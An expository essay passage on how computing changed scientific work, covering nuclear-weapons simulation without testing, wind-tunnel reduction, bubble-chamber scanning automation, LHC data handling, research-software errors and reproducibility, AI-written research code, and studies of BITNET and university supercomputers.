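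### Weapons without nuclear tests

The United States conducted more than 1,000 nuclear tests, the last in September 1992. President George H. W. Bush began a moratorium that October, and Bill Clinton extended it. In August 1995 Clinton endorsed a treaty banning all nuclear explosions, saying the heads of the weapons laboratories had assured him they could maintain the arsenal without testing. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, but the moratorium continued.

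The policy that replaced testing is called stockpile stewardship. The laboratories would monitor aging weapons, carry out experiments that stopped short of a nuclear explosion, and build much better simulations. *Delivering Insight* (Larzelere, 2009) is a history of the simulation program, the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI). Larzelere helped lead the program and wrote the history for Livermore, one of the three laboratories, so his account is well informed but sympathetic to the program.

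The laboratories had simulated weapons since ENIAC, but mostly in one or two dimensions, assuming the weapon was symmetrical in the others. This was good enough when a test would soon show whether the weapon worked. But as a weapon ages, a crack or patch of corrosion can appear in one place and break that symmetry, so simulating aging takes all three dimensions and far more arithmetic.

Livermore estimated that it would need 100 teraflops, or 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second, about 7,300 times the speed of its fastest computer in 1994. The planners thought they had only ten years to reach that speed, because by then most scientists with test experience would be retiring. Those scientists were the best judges of whether a simulation agreed with the old test records. At the pace Nordhaus found for the years up to 1980, a fixed budget would buy only 32 times as much computing after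 ten years.

ASCI made up the difference by spending more and by linking thousands of cheap processors like those in personal computers. The figures in the table come from Larzelere and the Advanced Simulation & Computing Program's *25 Years of Accomplishments* (2023), except those for El Capitan, which arrived a year later than planned.

| Year | Computer | Speed (teraflops) |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Livermore's fastest before ASCI | 0.0137 |
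| 1996 | ASCI Red | 1 |
| 2005 | Purple | 100 |
| 2005 | BlueGene/L | 280 |
| 2008 | Roadrunner | 1,000 |
| 2024 | El Capitan | about 1.7 million |

The laboratories completed their first three-dimensional simulation of a whole weapon exploding in fiscal year 2002. They reached 100 teraflops in October 2005, about a year after the date given in Science & Technology Review's *Computer Simulations in Support of National Security* (1998). The government planned to spend nearly $2.5 billion on the work through 2004, according to Route Fifty's *Nuke systems get $2.5b in race against time* (1998). Larzelere puts the cost of the first decade at more than $5.2 billion.

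Over 80 percent of that money paid for people. Before ASCI, a weapons simulation program often had one main author, but now teams of 20 to 30 worked on each for several years. Economists expect a general-purpose technology to need this kind of complementary investment. Congress's auditors complained in 1998 that the Energy Department was buying new supercomputers while its existing ones were underused. Larzelere replies that scientists needed to have such machines to learn how to program them.

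New experimental facilities cost money too, including the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser at Livermore, and a machine at Los Alamos that X-rays non-nuclear explosions. None could replace a full test, but the laboratories could check their computer programs against the facilities' measurements of materials and parts under extreme conditions.

### Margins and uncertainties

Every year the directors of the three laboratories must tell the government whether the weapons are safe and reliable and whether testing needs to resume. Since 2001 the laboratories have based their answers partly on a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). A committee of the National Academies, which advise the government on science, reviewed the method in 2009 in *Use of the QMU Methodology*.

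A car battery shows the principle. Suppose an engine needs about 350 amperes to start but might need 40 more, and the battery delivers about 500 but might deliver 60 less. The margin, *M*, is 500 − 350 = 150, and the uncertainty, *U*, is 40 + 60 = 100, so *M*/*U* is 1.5. Even in the worst case, the battery delivers 440 amperes, more than the 390 the engine needs. If the aging battery's estimated output falls to 430, *M* is 80 and *M*/*U* is 0.8. In the worst case, it now delivers only 370 amperes when the engine needs 390, so the car may not start.

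The laboratories want a ratio well above 1 because *U* is an estimate. The committee found the method valuable but warned that a few ratios are not a complete assessment. If one device in ten fails because of variations in manufacturing, using two raises the chance that at least one works to 99 percent. But if all the devices are identical and scientists are 90 percent sure that they work, a second device leaves that chance at 90 percent, since both will work or both will fail.

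The committee was more worried about how the laboratories calculated *U*. The laboratories mostly varied a program's inputs and recorded how much the results changed, which assumes that the program itself is sound. In practice they did not estimate the errors caused by too coarse a grid. Scientists could therefore blame the physics for an error that came from the grid, or the reverse. Winsberg described this difficulty in separating verification from validation. A senior manager at Sandia, the third laboratory, told the National Academies committee that measuring uncertainty was still a goal rather than a reality.

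### Codes fitted to old tests

The laboratories had also relied on tests to correct their programs. When a simulation disagreed with a test, programmers adjusted numbers in the code, which they called knobs, until the two matched. A program fitted this way can be accurate for conditions similar to those tested and wrong for others.

Suppose the true result of a process is the square of its input, and scientists have tested it at inputs of 4 and 6, getting 16 and 36. The straight line through both points is 10*x* − 24. At an input of 5, it gives 26 instead of 25, an error of 4 percent. At an input of 10, it gives 76 instead of 100, an error of 24 percent. The line fits both tests exactly, so scientists could not detect these errors from the test results alone.

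ASCI aimed to replace the simulations' adjustable parameters with better physics. The 2009 committee found that scientists were still adjusting parameters to fit chosen data, often from old nuclear tests. It also found no clear way to estimate how accurately a simulation would predict an experiment that nobody had done. Such estimates would require expert judgment, and the experts with test experience were leaving.

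The laboratories reply that they understand the weapons better now than when they could test them. They argue that a test mainly showed that a weapon worked, while simulations and smaller experiments help explain how it works and how it might fail. Outside reviewers have largely agreed. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) concluded that the United States could keep its weapons safe and reliable without nuclear tests for the foreseeable future. Marvin Adams, a member of that panel, also said that the weapons are better understood now than when they were being tested, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2012), which supports the test ban.

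The panel's conclusion depended on conditions, including enough money, skilled staff and modern factories. The panel also warned that recent inspections of the stockpile had not produced the data needed to assess aging in future. The evidence for the simulations is also indirect, because nobody has compared a prediction about an aged weapon with a nuclear explosion since 1992, whereas a weather center can check its forecast the next day. Confidence in the simulations depends on old tests and on experiments with parts and materials.

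### The testing debate in 2025 and 2026

In the autumn of 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that the Energy Department is responsible for testing the weapons and already runs non-explosive tests constantly. Some people took the order to mean nuclear explosions and others took it to mean missile tests, and later statements by the vice president and the defense secretary did not settle which he meant.

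The experts in Losey's *Experts* (2025) opposed full tests, arguing that other countries would follow and could then catch up with American knowledge. On this view, the large American collection of test records is an advantage, and simulation lets the laboratories keep using it while rivals cannot add to theirs.

On September 30, 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that runs the weapons program, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada. NNSA (2026) said the purpose was to improve detection of small nuclear explosions. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the experiment imitated a "decoupled" nuclear test, a kind that China is alleged to be conducting in secret. In such a test, a large underground cavity muffles the shaking that would reveal the explosion.

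### Finite elements

Engineers use many of the same methods as the weapons laboratories. To calculate how a solid object bends or breaks, they usually divide it into small pieces, called finite elements, and write an equation for how each piece responds to the forces at its corners. Pieces that touch must move together where they meet, so a computer has to solve all the equations together.

Two pieces are enough to show the method. Fix one end of a metal bar to a wall and pull the other with a force of 10 kilonewtons. The half next to the wall is thick and takes 20 kilonewtons to stretch by a millimeter, and the thin half takes 10. If the joint between them moves by *u*₁ and the free end by *u*₂, both measured in millimeters, the forces balance when

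30*u*₁ − 10*u*₂ = 0

−10*u*₁ + 10*u*₂ = 10

The solution is *u*₁ = 0.5 and *u*₂ = 1.5. A model of a car has many thousands of pieces, each free to move in three dimensions, but the program builds and solves the equations in the same way.

DYNA3D, a widely used program for simulating structures under sudden loads, came directly from weapons work. Livermore released it in the early 1980s. Larzelere reports that companies use a commercial version, LS-DYNA, to study problems ranging from the strength of beer cans to car crashes.

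### Fewer wings in the wind tunnel

Computational fluid dynamics simulates the flow of air and water, much as finite element methods simulate solids. In *Testimony of Michael Garrett*, Garrett (2006), a Boeing director, told the US Senate that the company tested 77 wings in wind tunnels to design its 767 airliner in 1980, but only 11 for the 787 about 25 years later. His chart includes counts of 38 and 18 for airliners in between. Boeing had used computational fluid dynamics for about 30 years by the time he testified.

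The starting figure is uncertain. Boeing (2003) had put the number of wings for the 767 at "more than 50", so the true reduction is between 78 and 86 percent. Counting wings also overstates the fall in testing. Boeing (2004) expected to try fewer than a dozen wings on the new airliner but still put testing at more than 15,000 hours. That is more than 625 days of continuous work in one tunnel, although engineers can use several at once.

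Garrett hoped that Boeing would one day test only two or three wings per airliner. Its progress so far had required a nearly 90-fold increase in computing capacity between 1996 and 2005. But he told the senators that Boeing would never eliminate wind-tunnel and flight tests, and that its programs still could not simulate some flight conditions very well. Eight years later, Boeing (2014) was testing models of its next airliner, the 777X, in tunnels in Britain and Seattle, partly to check its computer predictions.

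### Turbulence

Turbulence is a major reason for those gaps. Air flowing over a wing breaks into swirls, which break into smaller swirls until friction within the air stops them. On an airliner, the largest are meters across and the smallest roughly a hundredth of a millimeter. The small ones affect drag and determine where the air breaks away from the wing, so engineers cannot ignore them.

Suppose a program tracked all of them in one cubic meter of air. With cells a hundredth of a millimeter wide, it would need 10¹⁵ cells. Air moving at 250 meters per second crosses such a cell in 40 billionths of a second, so simulating one second of flight would take 25 million steps. If each cell needed 1,000 operations per step, a computer performing 10¹⁸ operations a second would take more than nine months. Engineers could greatly reduce the computation by using tiny cells only near the surface, but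 a wing is much bigger than a cubic meter and they need results for thousands of flight conditions.

They therefore use larger cells and add rules for the average effect of swirls too small for the grid to capture, much as weather forecasters do for clouds. The constants in these rules come partly from experiments. The rules work well when air flows smoothly along the wing, as at cruising speed, and much less well when it separates from the wing, as near a stall. Weapons scientists have a similar problem, and the 2009 committee stressed their need to model turbulence in three dimensions.

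### Designs outside the tested range

Under section 25.307 of the US safety rules for airliners, a manufacturer can use analysis instead of tests to prove a structure's strength only if experience has shown the method to be reliable for that kind of structure. Tests can also expose manufacturing faults that a simulation would miss, because simulations usually model the airplane as designed. Garrett said manufacturers still had to test their designs for noise, and he thought a full noise simulation was probably decades away.

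The wings that Boeing stopped testing were for airliners with the same basic layout as earlier ones, a tube with a swept-back wing and engines hung underneath, so its engineers could check their programs against decades of measurements. When NASA and Boeing studied a very different design, with long thin wings held up by struts, they ran five wind-tunnel campaigns. Warwick and Norris explain in *Wind Tunnel Tests Advance Alternative For Fuel-Efficient Narrowbody* that developers of unusual aircraft need the tunnels to check their models and fill gaps in their understanding.

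The same limit applies to weapons. The National Research Council's panel thought that countries with nuclear weapons could probably modify them without testing, provided the changes fell within "the design range of their test experience". American laboratories have done so with the B61 bomb, combining most of its versions into one without a nuclear test. They still tested the new version physically by dropping, shaking and heating it. The Advanced Simulation & Computing Program now expects to help develop weapons that could be very different from the current ones. Past tests provide much weaker support for simulations of such weapons.

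In both cases, simulation reduced testing more for designs that resembled old ones than for new kinds of design. Engineers can also run a few tests and use the results to simulate many other cases. In August 2026, Sandia announced the second and last full-scale crash test of a new truck for carrying nuclear weapons, in which rockets drove the truck into a barrier. *The US Is Building a New Truck for Nukes* (Lee, 2026) reports that engineers will use the measurements to build a simulation of many other kinds of crash.

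## Did computers save scientific labor?

In particle physics, where the change is best documented, computers reduced the human work needed for each measurement several-fold. Laboratories still needed people, and physicists used the time saved to measure more particles. Writing and checking programs became a growing share of the work.

### Photographs by the million

From the 1950s to the 1980s, the main tool for studying new particles was the bubble chamber, a tank of liquid on the point of boiling. A charged particle crossing the liquid leaves a line of bubbles, which cameras photograph from several angles. *In the tracks of the bubble chamber* (Wenninger, 2004) reports that laboratories around the world built more than 100 chambers and took more than 100 million stereo pictures.

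People had to examine bubble chamber photographs by eye, and research groups copied the way Cecil Powell had organized similar work at the University of Bristol. Powell recorded particles in photographic plates, and from 1939 he hired women without physics training to search the plates under microscopes. Creţu reports in *Human Computers as Instruments* that a plate of four square centimeters held about 1,700 tracks and took 60 hours to scan, or about two minutes a track. She argues that laboratories treated such workers as instruments and gave them little credit for what they found. Most of the bubble chamber scanners were also women.

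A scanner projected the film onto a table and looked for interesting collisions. An operator then measured points along each track, because the chamber sat in a magnet and the curve of a track gives the particle's momentum:

p = 0.3 × B × R

Here p is the momentum in GeV/c (the usual unit in particle physics), B is the magnetic field in teslas, and R is the radius of the curve in meters. In a field of 2 teslas, a particle with a momentum of 6 GeV/c follows a circle with a radius of 10 meters. Over half a meter, its track departs from a straight line by 3 millimeters. On film, where the image was about 15 times smaller, the departure is 0.2 millimeters, so measuring it wrong by 0.01 millimeters would make the momentum wrong by 5 percent.

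### Berkeley's measuring machines

When Luis Alvarez proposed a 72-inch chamber for his group at Berkeley in 1955, his plan already included semiautomatic machines to measure the film and computers to reconstruct the tracks. The first measuring machine, called the Franckenstein after its designer Jack Franck, was working reliably in 1957. An operator placed a cross hair on a track, and the machine kept the track centered while recording its coordinates.

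*Analysis of Bubble Chamber Data* (Humphrey and Rosenfeld, 1963) describes a group of about 20 physicists with doctorates, 20 graduate students and 20 computing staff. Processing the film from the 72-inch chamber took another 60 full-time scanning and measuring technicians and 20 maintenance technicians. Four Franckensteins ran 120 hours a week and measured about six collisions an hour each, or 140,000 a year. If a technician worked 1,800 hours a year, each collision took about three-quarters of an hour of scanning and measuring technicians' time. Only about half of the measurements ended up in published physics. The rest failed, were of collisions outside the usable part of the chamber, or fitted no interesting hypothesis.

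The larger saving was in calculation. Physicists had to adjust the measured tracks of each collision, within their margins of error, until energy and momentum balanced. Before computers, they did this by moving points on a plot of a sphere. Alvarez (1969), in *Recent Developments in Particle Physics*, recalled that an experienced physicist could solve only a few such problems a day. At four a day and 250 days a year, the output of 1963 would have taken 140 physicists working full time.

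Writing the programs that replaced this work took physicists away from physics. A visitor who saw a pile of unanalyzed printouts told Alvarez that it was a "foolish deployment of our forces" to have so many people programming. The visitor said that if they went back to plotting by hand, they would have some important results in a month or two. Alvarez answered that the group would do far more physics over the following years with the programs, and its later output supports him.

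The group's next machine, the Spiral Reader, recorded all the tracks from a collision in one sweep, and a computer then separated them from the background. In 1968 two Spiral Readers measured 1.25 million collisions, about nine times the group's output in 1963. Alvarez says the staff had grown only modestly. Even if the number of technicians had grown by half since 1963, each collision took less than eight minutes of their time.

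Computers also created new work. One program printed every graph that might be of interest, in documents three inches thick, and physicists leafed through them for bumps that could be new particles. If chance produces a convincing bump in one graph in 100, a stack of 300 will contain about three such bumps. Alvarez therefore asked for a program that drew 100 imitation graphs with no new particle in them, and colleagues tried to pick out the real graph mixed in with them. The first physicist tested, who did not know that his own graph was in the pile, dismissed it and chose two of the imitations as significant.

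### CERN's attempt to remove the operator

At CERN, Paul Hough and Brian Powell began work in September 1959 on a machine meant to minimize human intervention. In the Hough–Powell device, a spot of light 0.015 millimeters wide crossed each photograph about 1,500 times, and a computer received the position of every dark point. A program then searched these points for expected patterns.

Powell's *The Analysis of Track Chamber Photographs Using Flying Spot Digitizers* lists the first five experiments CERN processed with this device and a close relative, all completed in 1964 and 1965. Four of them used spark chambers, which produce much simpler pictures than bubble chambers do.

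| Type of picture | Human help | Rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Spark chamber (three experiments) | None | 320 to 1,800 pictures |
| Spark chamber, resembling simple bubble chamber pictures | A list of pictures and the rough location of each collision | 120 collisions |
| Bubble chamber | Three rough points on every track | 70 collisions |

Seventy collisions an hour is nearly 12 times the rate of a Franckenstein. But somebody had already searched the film for these collisions and marked every track, so the rate leaves out much of the human work. Developing the device also took almost six years, during which the project grew from a part-time activity for one or two people to a full-time job for more than thirty.

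The machine measured about as reliably as a person. When CERN compared 691 collisions measured both by machine and by hand, the interpretations differed in 23 cases. The machine was wrong in 11 of these and the hand measurement in seven, and nobody had resolved the other five.

Finding the collisions was much harder to automate. Powell wrote that "if something unexpected occurs, the computer is no help", because a program that searches one region for a cross will miss a cross just outside it. At Berkeley, Humphrey and Rosenfeld thought computers "compete rather badly with humans doing pattern recognition" but do better at counting and measuring. In practice the two laboratories divided the work in much the same way, with people finding the collisions and machines measuring them. They differed more over how long the people would be needed, though even at Berkeley some expected that computers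 would soon scan millions of pictures a year.

In *Fortran, physics, and human nature*, the historian Galison (1992) treats these machines as rival answers to the question of what physicists should do themselves and what they could leave to technicians or computers. Scanners fed the machines, but they also studied atlases of ordinary pictures so that they would notice and report unusual ones. Galison says in Edge's *Epistemic Virtues* that by the time a report reached someone like Alvarez, that person "could say they discovered something".

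Some scanners moved into other technical work as the machines changed, though the two examples here are too few to show what became of most. Janet Landis joined the Berkeley group in 1957, scanned and measured film, operated the computer, and later trained and supervised others. Madeleine Znoy, who described scanning to CERN as "true detective work", later worked on two of CERN's electronic experiments.

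### Triggers and the grid

Automatic measurement never kept pace with the cameras that photographed particle collisions. By 1977 physicists wanted experiments at least ten times larger than any bubble chamber had provided. In *Hybrid Bubble Chamber Systems*, Ballam and Watt (1977) calculated that laboratories able to measure 2 million collisions a year together would need more than ten years to measure every collision in one such experiment. They wrote that early promises about data analysis had fallen short by a factor of ten. According to STFC, the British research agency, some film was never analyzed, even though computers had replaced many scanning teams by the late 1970s.

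Physicists escaped the backlog mostly by taking fewer pictures. Electronic detectors around a bubble chamber could signal within moments that something interesting had happened, and the lights flashed for a photograph only after that signal. Fully electronic detectors later replaced the chambers, and scanning jobs had largely disappeared by the mid-1980s.

This change had a scientific drawback that physicists had long argued about. According to Galison's *Abbild und Logik*, physicists who worked with photographs valued a camera that recorded everything, and distrusted colleagues whose electronics selected data before recording it. Those colleagues replied that a physicist who only studied pictures afterwards was no longer running an experiment. The objection to early selection has some merit, because physicists can go back to old film but can't recover a collision that a detector did not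 record.

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN depends completely on selecting data early. Bunches of protons cross about 40 million times a second inside each of its two largest detectors, and a filter called a trigger selects which crossings to keep. Custom electronics reduce the 40 million to about 100,000 within a few millionths of a second, and ordinary computers reduce these to a few thousand, or roughly one in 10,000 of the original crossings. If a program discards a new kind of particle because nobody expected it, nobody can find it in the data later.

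Even so, by 2025 the collider had produced an exabyte (a million terabytes) of stored data, kept on 60,000 magnetic tapes. *CERN hits one exabyte of stored experimental data from the LHC* (Harris, 2025) reports that CERN expects this to be a tenth of what it will have to store and process over the next ten years. The latest run of proton collisions ended on May 19, 2026, according to *Accelerator Report* (Mikulec, Argyropoulos and Velotti, 2026), and an upgraded collider, due to start in mid-2030, will generate ten times as much data.

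No single laboratory could process all this, so physicists share the work across a worldwide grid. In June 2026 the grid had more than 140 sites in over 40 countries (Litmaath, 2026, *WLCG evolution towards the High-Luminosity LHC*). *Tackling the computing challenge* (Crépé-Renaudin, 2026) puts its capacity at about 1.5 million processor cores and 3 exabytes of storage, counting copies and processed data as well as the original recordings. In 2025 data moved between sites at up to 150 gigabytes a second.

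Nobody at the LHC measures tracks by hand, yet papers from each of its two largest experiments list around 3,000 authors. Many of them built or run the detectors, so computing explains only part of the growth since Alvarez's time. But many also write and maintain the software that selects, reconstructs and analyzes the collisions, work that hardly existed in 1955.

### Scientists as programmers

Programming has become part of the job in most sciences. Hannay and colleagues surveyed nearly 2,000 scientists online in late 2008 for *How Do Scientists Develop and Use Scientific Software?* (2009). Respondents spent, on average, about 30 percent of their working time developing software. Most had learned to do it mainly by themselves or from colleagues. Anyone could answer the survey, so it probably attracted scientists who programmed more than most.

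The Software Sustainability Institute, a British group that promotes better research software, avoided some of this problem in 2014 by choosing researchers at random from 15 leading universities. Of the 417 who replied, 92 percent used research software and 69 percent said their work would not be practical without it. Fifty-six percent wrote their own, and a fifth of those had no training in software development. Nangia and Katz (2017) surveyed American postdoctoral researchers. Of the 209 who answered, 95 percent used research software and 63 percent said they could not have done their research without it, but only 28 percent wrote their own. Just over half of the 209 had no training in software development.

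These surveys show that much of scientific labor is now programming, which many scientists learn on the job. They do not establish whether scientists work more or fewer hours than they would without computers.

Universities were slow to create posts for people who write research software full time. They often hired programmers as postdoctoral researchers on short contracts and then judged them by their papers, although the software left them little time to write any. In 2012 a group that met in Oxford coined the title "research software engineer" to help make the work a recognized career. Many British universities have since set up central teams of these engineers, and a professional society followed in 2019.

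### A change of sign

Mistakes in research software can waste years of other people's work. In 2001 Geoffrey Chang, a crystallographer at the Scripps Research Institute, published the structure of MsbA, a protein that moves molecules across bacterial membranes. His group then published related structures, and other scientists cited the first paper hundreds of times.

As in Kendrew's work on myoglobin, the X-ray spots did not show how the waves lined up. One way to recover this information is to compare pairs of spots that would be equally strong without heavy atoms in the crystal but differ slightly with them. If one spot in a pair measures 105 and its partner 100, the difference is +5. Chang's laboratory used a data-reduction program that was not part of any standard package. It swapped the two columns of measurements, so this difference became −5. With the sign of every difference reversed,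 the calculation gave a mirror image of the true map. The 2001 map was too blurred for the mistake to be obvious, and the group fitted the protein into it.

In September 2006, Roger Dawson and Kaspar Locher in Zurich published the structure of a similar protein, which looked very different from Chang's. Chang traced the problem to the swapped columns and retracted five papers. By then the error had wasted other researchers' time. *Science* reported that one biochemist had struggled to publish experiments on such proteins because his results contradicted Chang's structure.

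The program had run throughout without reporting an error. In simulation terminology, this was a failure of verification, and only an independent measurement revealed it.

### False positives in brain scans

Brain-imaging software had a less clear-cut problem. Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen at many thousands of points in the brain. To decide whether a task activates a region, researchers often look for a cluster of neighboring active points large enough that it is unlikely to occur by chance. The software calculates the minimum cluster size, which should produce a false positive 5 percent of the time.

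In *Cluster Failure*, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016) tested three popular software packages on resting scans of 499 healthy people. They repeatedly divided the people into random groups and compared the groups. No real difference existed between them, so any cluster the software reported was a false positive. Across about three million comparisons, some settings produced false positives up to 70 percent of the time.

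The main cause was that the packages assumed the similarity between neighboring points fades faster with distance than it does in real brains. Large clusters therefore arise by chance more often than the packages calculated. One package also had a programming error that went unnoticed for 15 years, but it accounted for only a small part of the problem.

The paper originally said that its results called into question some 40,000 studies, roughly the field's whole literature, and newspapers repeated the number. Nichols soon estimated that about 3,500 studies had used the least reliable settings, and the journal published a correction that replaced the 40,000 with "a number of" studies. The 3,500 is an upper limit on the conclusions at risk, because a strong effect would survive a stricter test. Identifying the results that hold up would require reanalyzing old data, which many groups had not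 kept or shared.

### Rerunning published code

The most direct way for other scientists to check a calculation is to run it again. *A Large-Scale Study on Research Code Quality and Execution* (Trisovic and colleagues, 2022) tested this with more than 9,000 files written in R, a language for statistics. Researchers had deposited the files in a Harvard archive so that others could repeat their work. On the first run, 74 percent stopped with an error. After the team automatically fixed common problems, such as file locations that existed only on the author's computer, 56 percent still failed.

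Samuel and Mietchen (2024), in *Computational Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks from Biomedical Publications*, collected 27,271 Jupyter notebooks, which are documents that combine code with its results. Most could not be tested for reproducibility, usually because they did not list the other software they needed or because that software would no longer install.

| Stage | Notebooks |
|---|---|
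| Collected | 27,271 |
| Required software installed successfully | 10,388 |
| Ran to the end without an error | 1,203 |
| Gave the same results as the original | 879 |

The team therefore succeeded with 3 percent of all the notebooks, or 8 percent of those it could properly test. Both studies used automatic methods and did not ask the authors for help, so a patient colleague would succeed more often. The colleague's extra work is also labor, and it usually goes unrecorded.

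Whether a program runs does not show whether the original result was right. Chang's program would have run successfully every time, even though its results were wrong.

### AI-written research code

Language models can now write much of this code, and scientists have adopted them quickly. How much time they save is harder to measure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, ran a randomized trial in 2025 with 16 experienced programmers working on 246 tasks in software they knew well. With AI they took 19 percent longer, although they believed afterwards that it had made them 20 percent faster. METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that programmers from the original trial took about 18 percent less time with AI, though the margin of error included no change. Many participants held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, so the second trial probably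 missed some of the largest savings.

Unlike METR's participants, many scientists who program have little training and are writing something new. AI may save them much more time, but they are also less likely to notice a mistake. *More Code, Less Validation* (O'Brien et al., 2025) surveyed 868 scientists who program and found that the least experienced used AI most. Those who made little use of testing and code review tended to report larger gains in productivity. The best predictor of how productive people felt was how many lines of AI-written code they accepted at a time. The survey recorded impressions rather than finished work, and METR's first trial suggests that such impressions can be badly wrong.

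*ResearchCodeBench* (2025) had models write 212 missing pieces of code from recent machine-learning papers, tested the results, and examined the errors. The best model at the time passed fewer than 40 percent. Models have improved greatly since then, so the score is a poor guide to current ones, but the kinds of errors are more informative. More than half of the failures were errors of logic, in which the code was valid but did not do what the paper described. These mistakes would not trigger an error message, so someone has to know what the answer should look like or write a test that catches them.

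## Who gained from wider access to computing?

By 1969 every university in Aldighieri and Malpassi's sample had a computer, but most scientists still had to share one machine with the whole campus. Access widened over the next few decades through cheaper computers, networks and shared supercomputers. Economists have found that the gains from networks and supercomputers were uneven. Networks helped middle-ranked universities most, while campus supercomputers were associated with higher output mainly in fields that already relied heavily on calculation.

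### From the computer center to the desk

Early users handed a deck of cards to an operator and came back hours later for a printout, so one misplaced comma could delay their work by a day. Time-sharing removed most of that wait by having the computer switch among many terminals so quickly that each user seemed to have it to themselves. Dartmouth College started a time-sharing system in 1964, and its mathematicians wrote BASIC, a simple programming language meant for students in any subject.

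Minicomputers let laboratories have their own computers. The Digital Equipment Corporation introduced the PDP-8 in 1965 at about $18,000, roughly an eightieth of the price of a UNIVAC I in 1951. Experimental physicists, chemists and physiologists used minicomputers to control their instruments and record the readings.

Social scientists gained more from statistical software packages. With SPSS, which the political scientist Norman Nie and two colleagues created at Stanford in 1968, a researcher could run a standard analysis by typing a few commands instead of writing a program. During the 1980s, personal computers let people run such packages at their desks.

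The largest calculations still needed supercomputers. After Lax's panel called for wider access to them, the National Science Foundation (NSF) set up five national centers in 1985 and 1986. These mostly served physicists, chemists, astronomers and atmospheric scientists. Universities also bought their own supercomputers. In *High Performance Computing Instrumentation and Research Productivity in U.S. Universities*, Apon, Ngo and colleagues (2010) counted 43 American academic institutions on the first Top 500 list of the world's fastest computers, in 1993. By 2009, more than 100 had appeared on at least one edition of the list.

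### Why the life sciences came late

Most biologists had no backlog of unsolved equations, and their evidence was largely specimens, notes and photographs, which somebody had to turn into numbers before a computer could help. Crystallographers such as Kendrew were an exception, as were the physiologists with laboratory minicomputers. Biologists' demand for computing grew after 1977, when new methods made DNA much easier to read. A DNA sequence is already a string of letters, so a program can compare it with every other known sequence. From 1982, the public database GenBank collected these sequences in one place.

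Supercomputers reached biology later still. Using data on 204 institutions from 1993 to 2007, Apon and colleagues found that a university's Top 500 rankings had a correlation of 0.65 with its NSF funding, but only 0.12 with its funding from the National Institutes of Health, the main American sponsor of medical research. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship.) By 2015–22, biophysics had become the second most common field among the 711 supercomputing projects studied in *Innovation Under Resource Constraints* (Boudou and McKeon, 2024).

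### BITNET and collaboration

BITNET, an early academic network, carried email, files and mailing lists between universities. It began in May 1981 with a link between the City University of New York and Yale, and 365 American universities had joined by 1990. Directors of campus computing centers usually decided when to join, so the date probably had little to do with any department's research plans. Economists can therefore compare universities that had joined with those that had not.

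*Restructuring Research* (Agrawal and Goldfarb, 2006) tracks joint publications between every possible pair of 270 universities, using papers from seven electrical engineering journals between 1981 and 1991. Once both universities in a pair had joined the BITNET computer network, the chance that they published together in a given year rose by about 40 percent on average, or nearer 50 percent in the paper's simplest estimate. The gain was largest when one university was top-ranked and the other middle-ranked, especially if they were close together. One plausible reason is that a top university could run an experiment on expensive equipment and send the data to a partner for analysis, while the two groups still met in person to exchange ideas.

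This result concerns who worked with whom. The seven journals did not publish more papers as the network grew, so the data can't show whether BITNET increased the total amount of research.

Ding, Levin and colleagues (2009), in *The Impact of Information Technology on Scientists' Productivity, Quality and Collaboration Patterns*, followed 3,771 life scientists at 430 institutions over 25 years. On average, BITNET had no significant effect on how many papers they published, but the estimates differed by university rank. The table measures quality by how often other researchers cite the journals the scientists published in.

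| Rank of university | Papers per scientist | Journal quality |
|---|---|---|
| Top 25 | No significant change | 11% higher |
| 26 to 50 | 17% more | No significant change |
| Below 50 | 6% more | No significant change |

Women also published 13 percent more after their universities joined, a significantly larger gain than men's. Ding and colleagues had expected women and scientists at lower-ranked universities to benefit more, because both groups had fewer chances to move or to find colleagues nearby. But they made 60 estimates, covering ten groups, three outcomes and two network technologies, and about three could look significant by chance alone. The gain at middle-ranked universities is more believable than most because Agrawal and Goldfarb found a similar pattern in a different field.

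Patents are a third measure. Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger (2022), in *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation*, counted university patents by inventors living within 15 miles of each campus, and compared universities that had joined BITNET with those that joined later. Joining added 0.3 patents a year per 100,000 local people, or 34 percent of the average at connected universities. That percentage is unstable because many universities had hardly any patents. A method that estimates proportional changes directly gives an increase of 11 percent.

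About 60 percent of the extra patents came from teams with at least one new member, and nearly all the gain was at universities outside dense urban areas. The average patent received 13 percent fewer citations than before, so the additional ones were probably somewhat less valuable. Wernsdorf and colleagues found no significant change in patents by nearby companies without university ties. This is some evidence that a local boom did not cause the increase, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule one out.

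### Universities with their own supercomputers

Supercomputers are harder to study because universities choose whether to buy them. *Assessing the Effect of High Performance Computing Capabilities on Academic Research Output* (Apon, Ngo and colleagues, 2014) compared departments in eight disciplines, using data from 2005–06. It counted a department as having a supercomputer if its university had appeared on the Top 500 list since 2000.

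Each department's score measures how many papers and doctorates it produced, given its number of faculty and its incoming graduate students' test scores. A score of 0.5 means the best comparable departments produced twice as much.

| Discipline | Average score with a supercomputer | Without | Clearly higher with one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.63 | 0.35 | Yes |
| Civil engineering | 0.63 | 0.47 | Yes |
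| Physics | 0.95 | 0.86 | Yes |
| Ecology and evolution | 0.69 | 0.62 | Depends on the method |
| Computer science | 0.53 | 0.50 | No |
| Economics | 0.56 | 0.64 | No |
| English | 0.94 | 0.92 | No |
| History | 0.94 | 0.94 | Yes, but tiny |

(Physics, English and history needed a more lenient scoring method, so their scores are not comparable with the others.)

Universities with supercomputers did not score clearly higher in economics or English, as they should have if they were simply better at everything. That makes it more likely that the machines helped chemists, engineers and physicists. But, as with the first campus computers, a university may have spent more on those subjects at the same time, and the scores do not adjust for that spending. Apon and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot test for causation. The history result may come from too small a sample, though they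 note that some historians had begun using supercomputers to analyze digitized texts.

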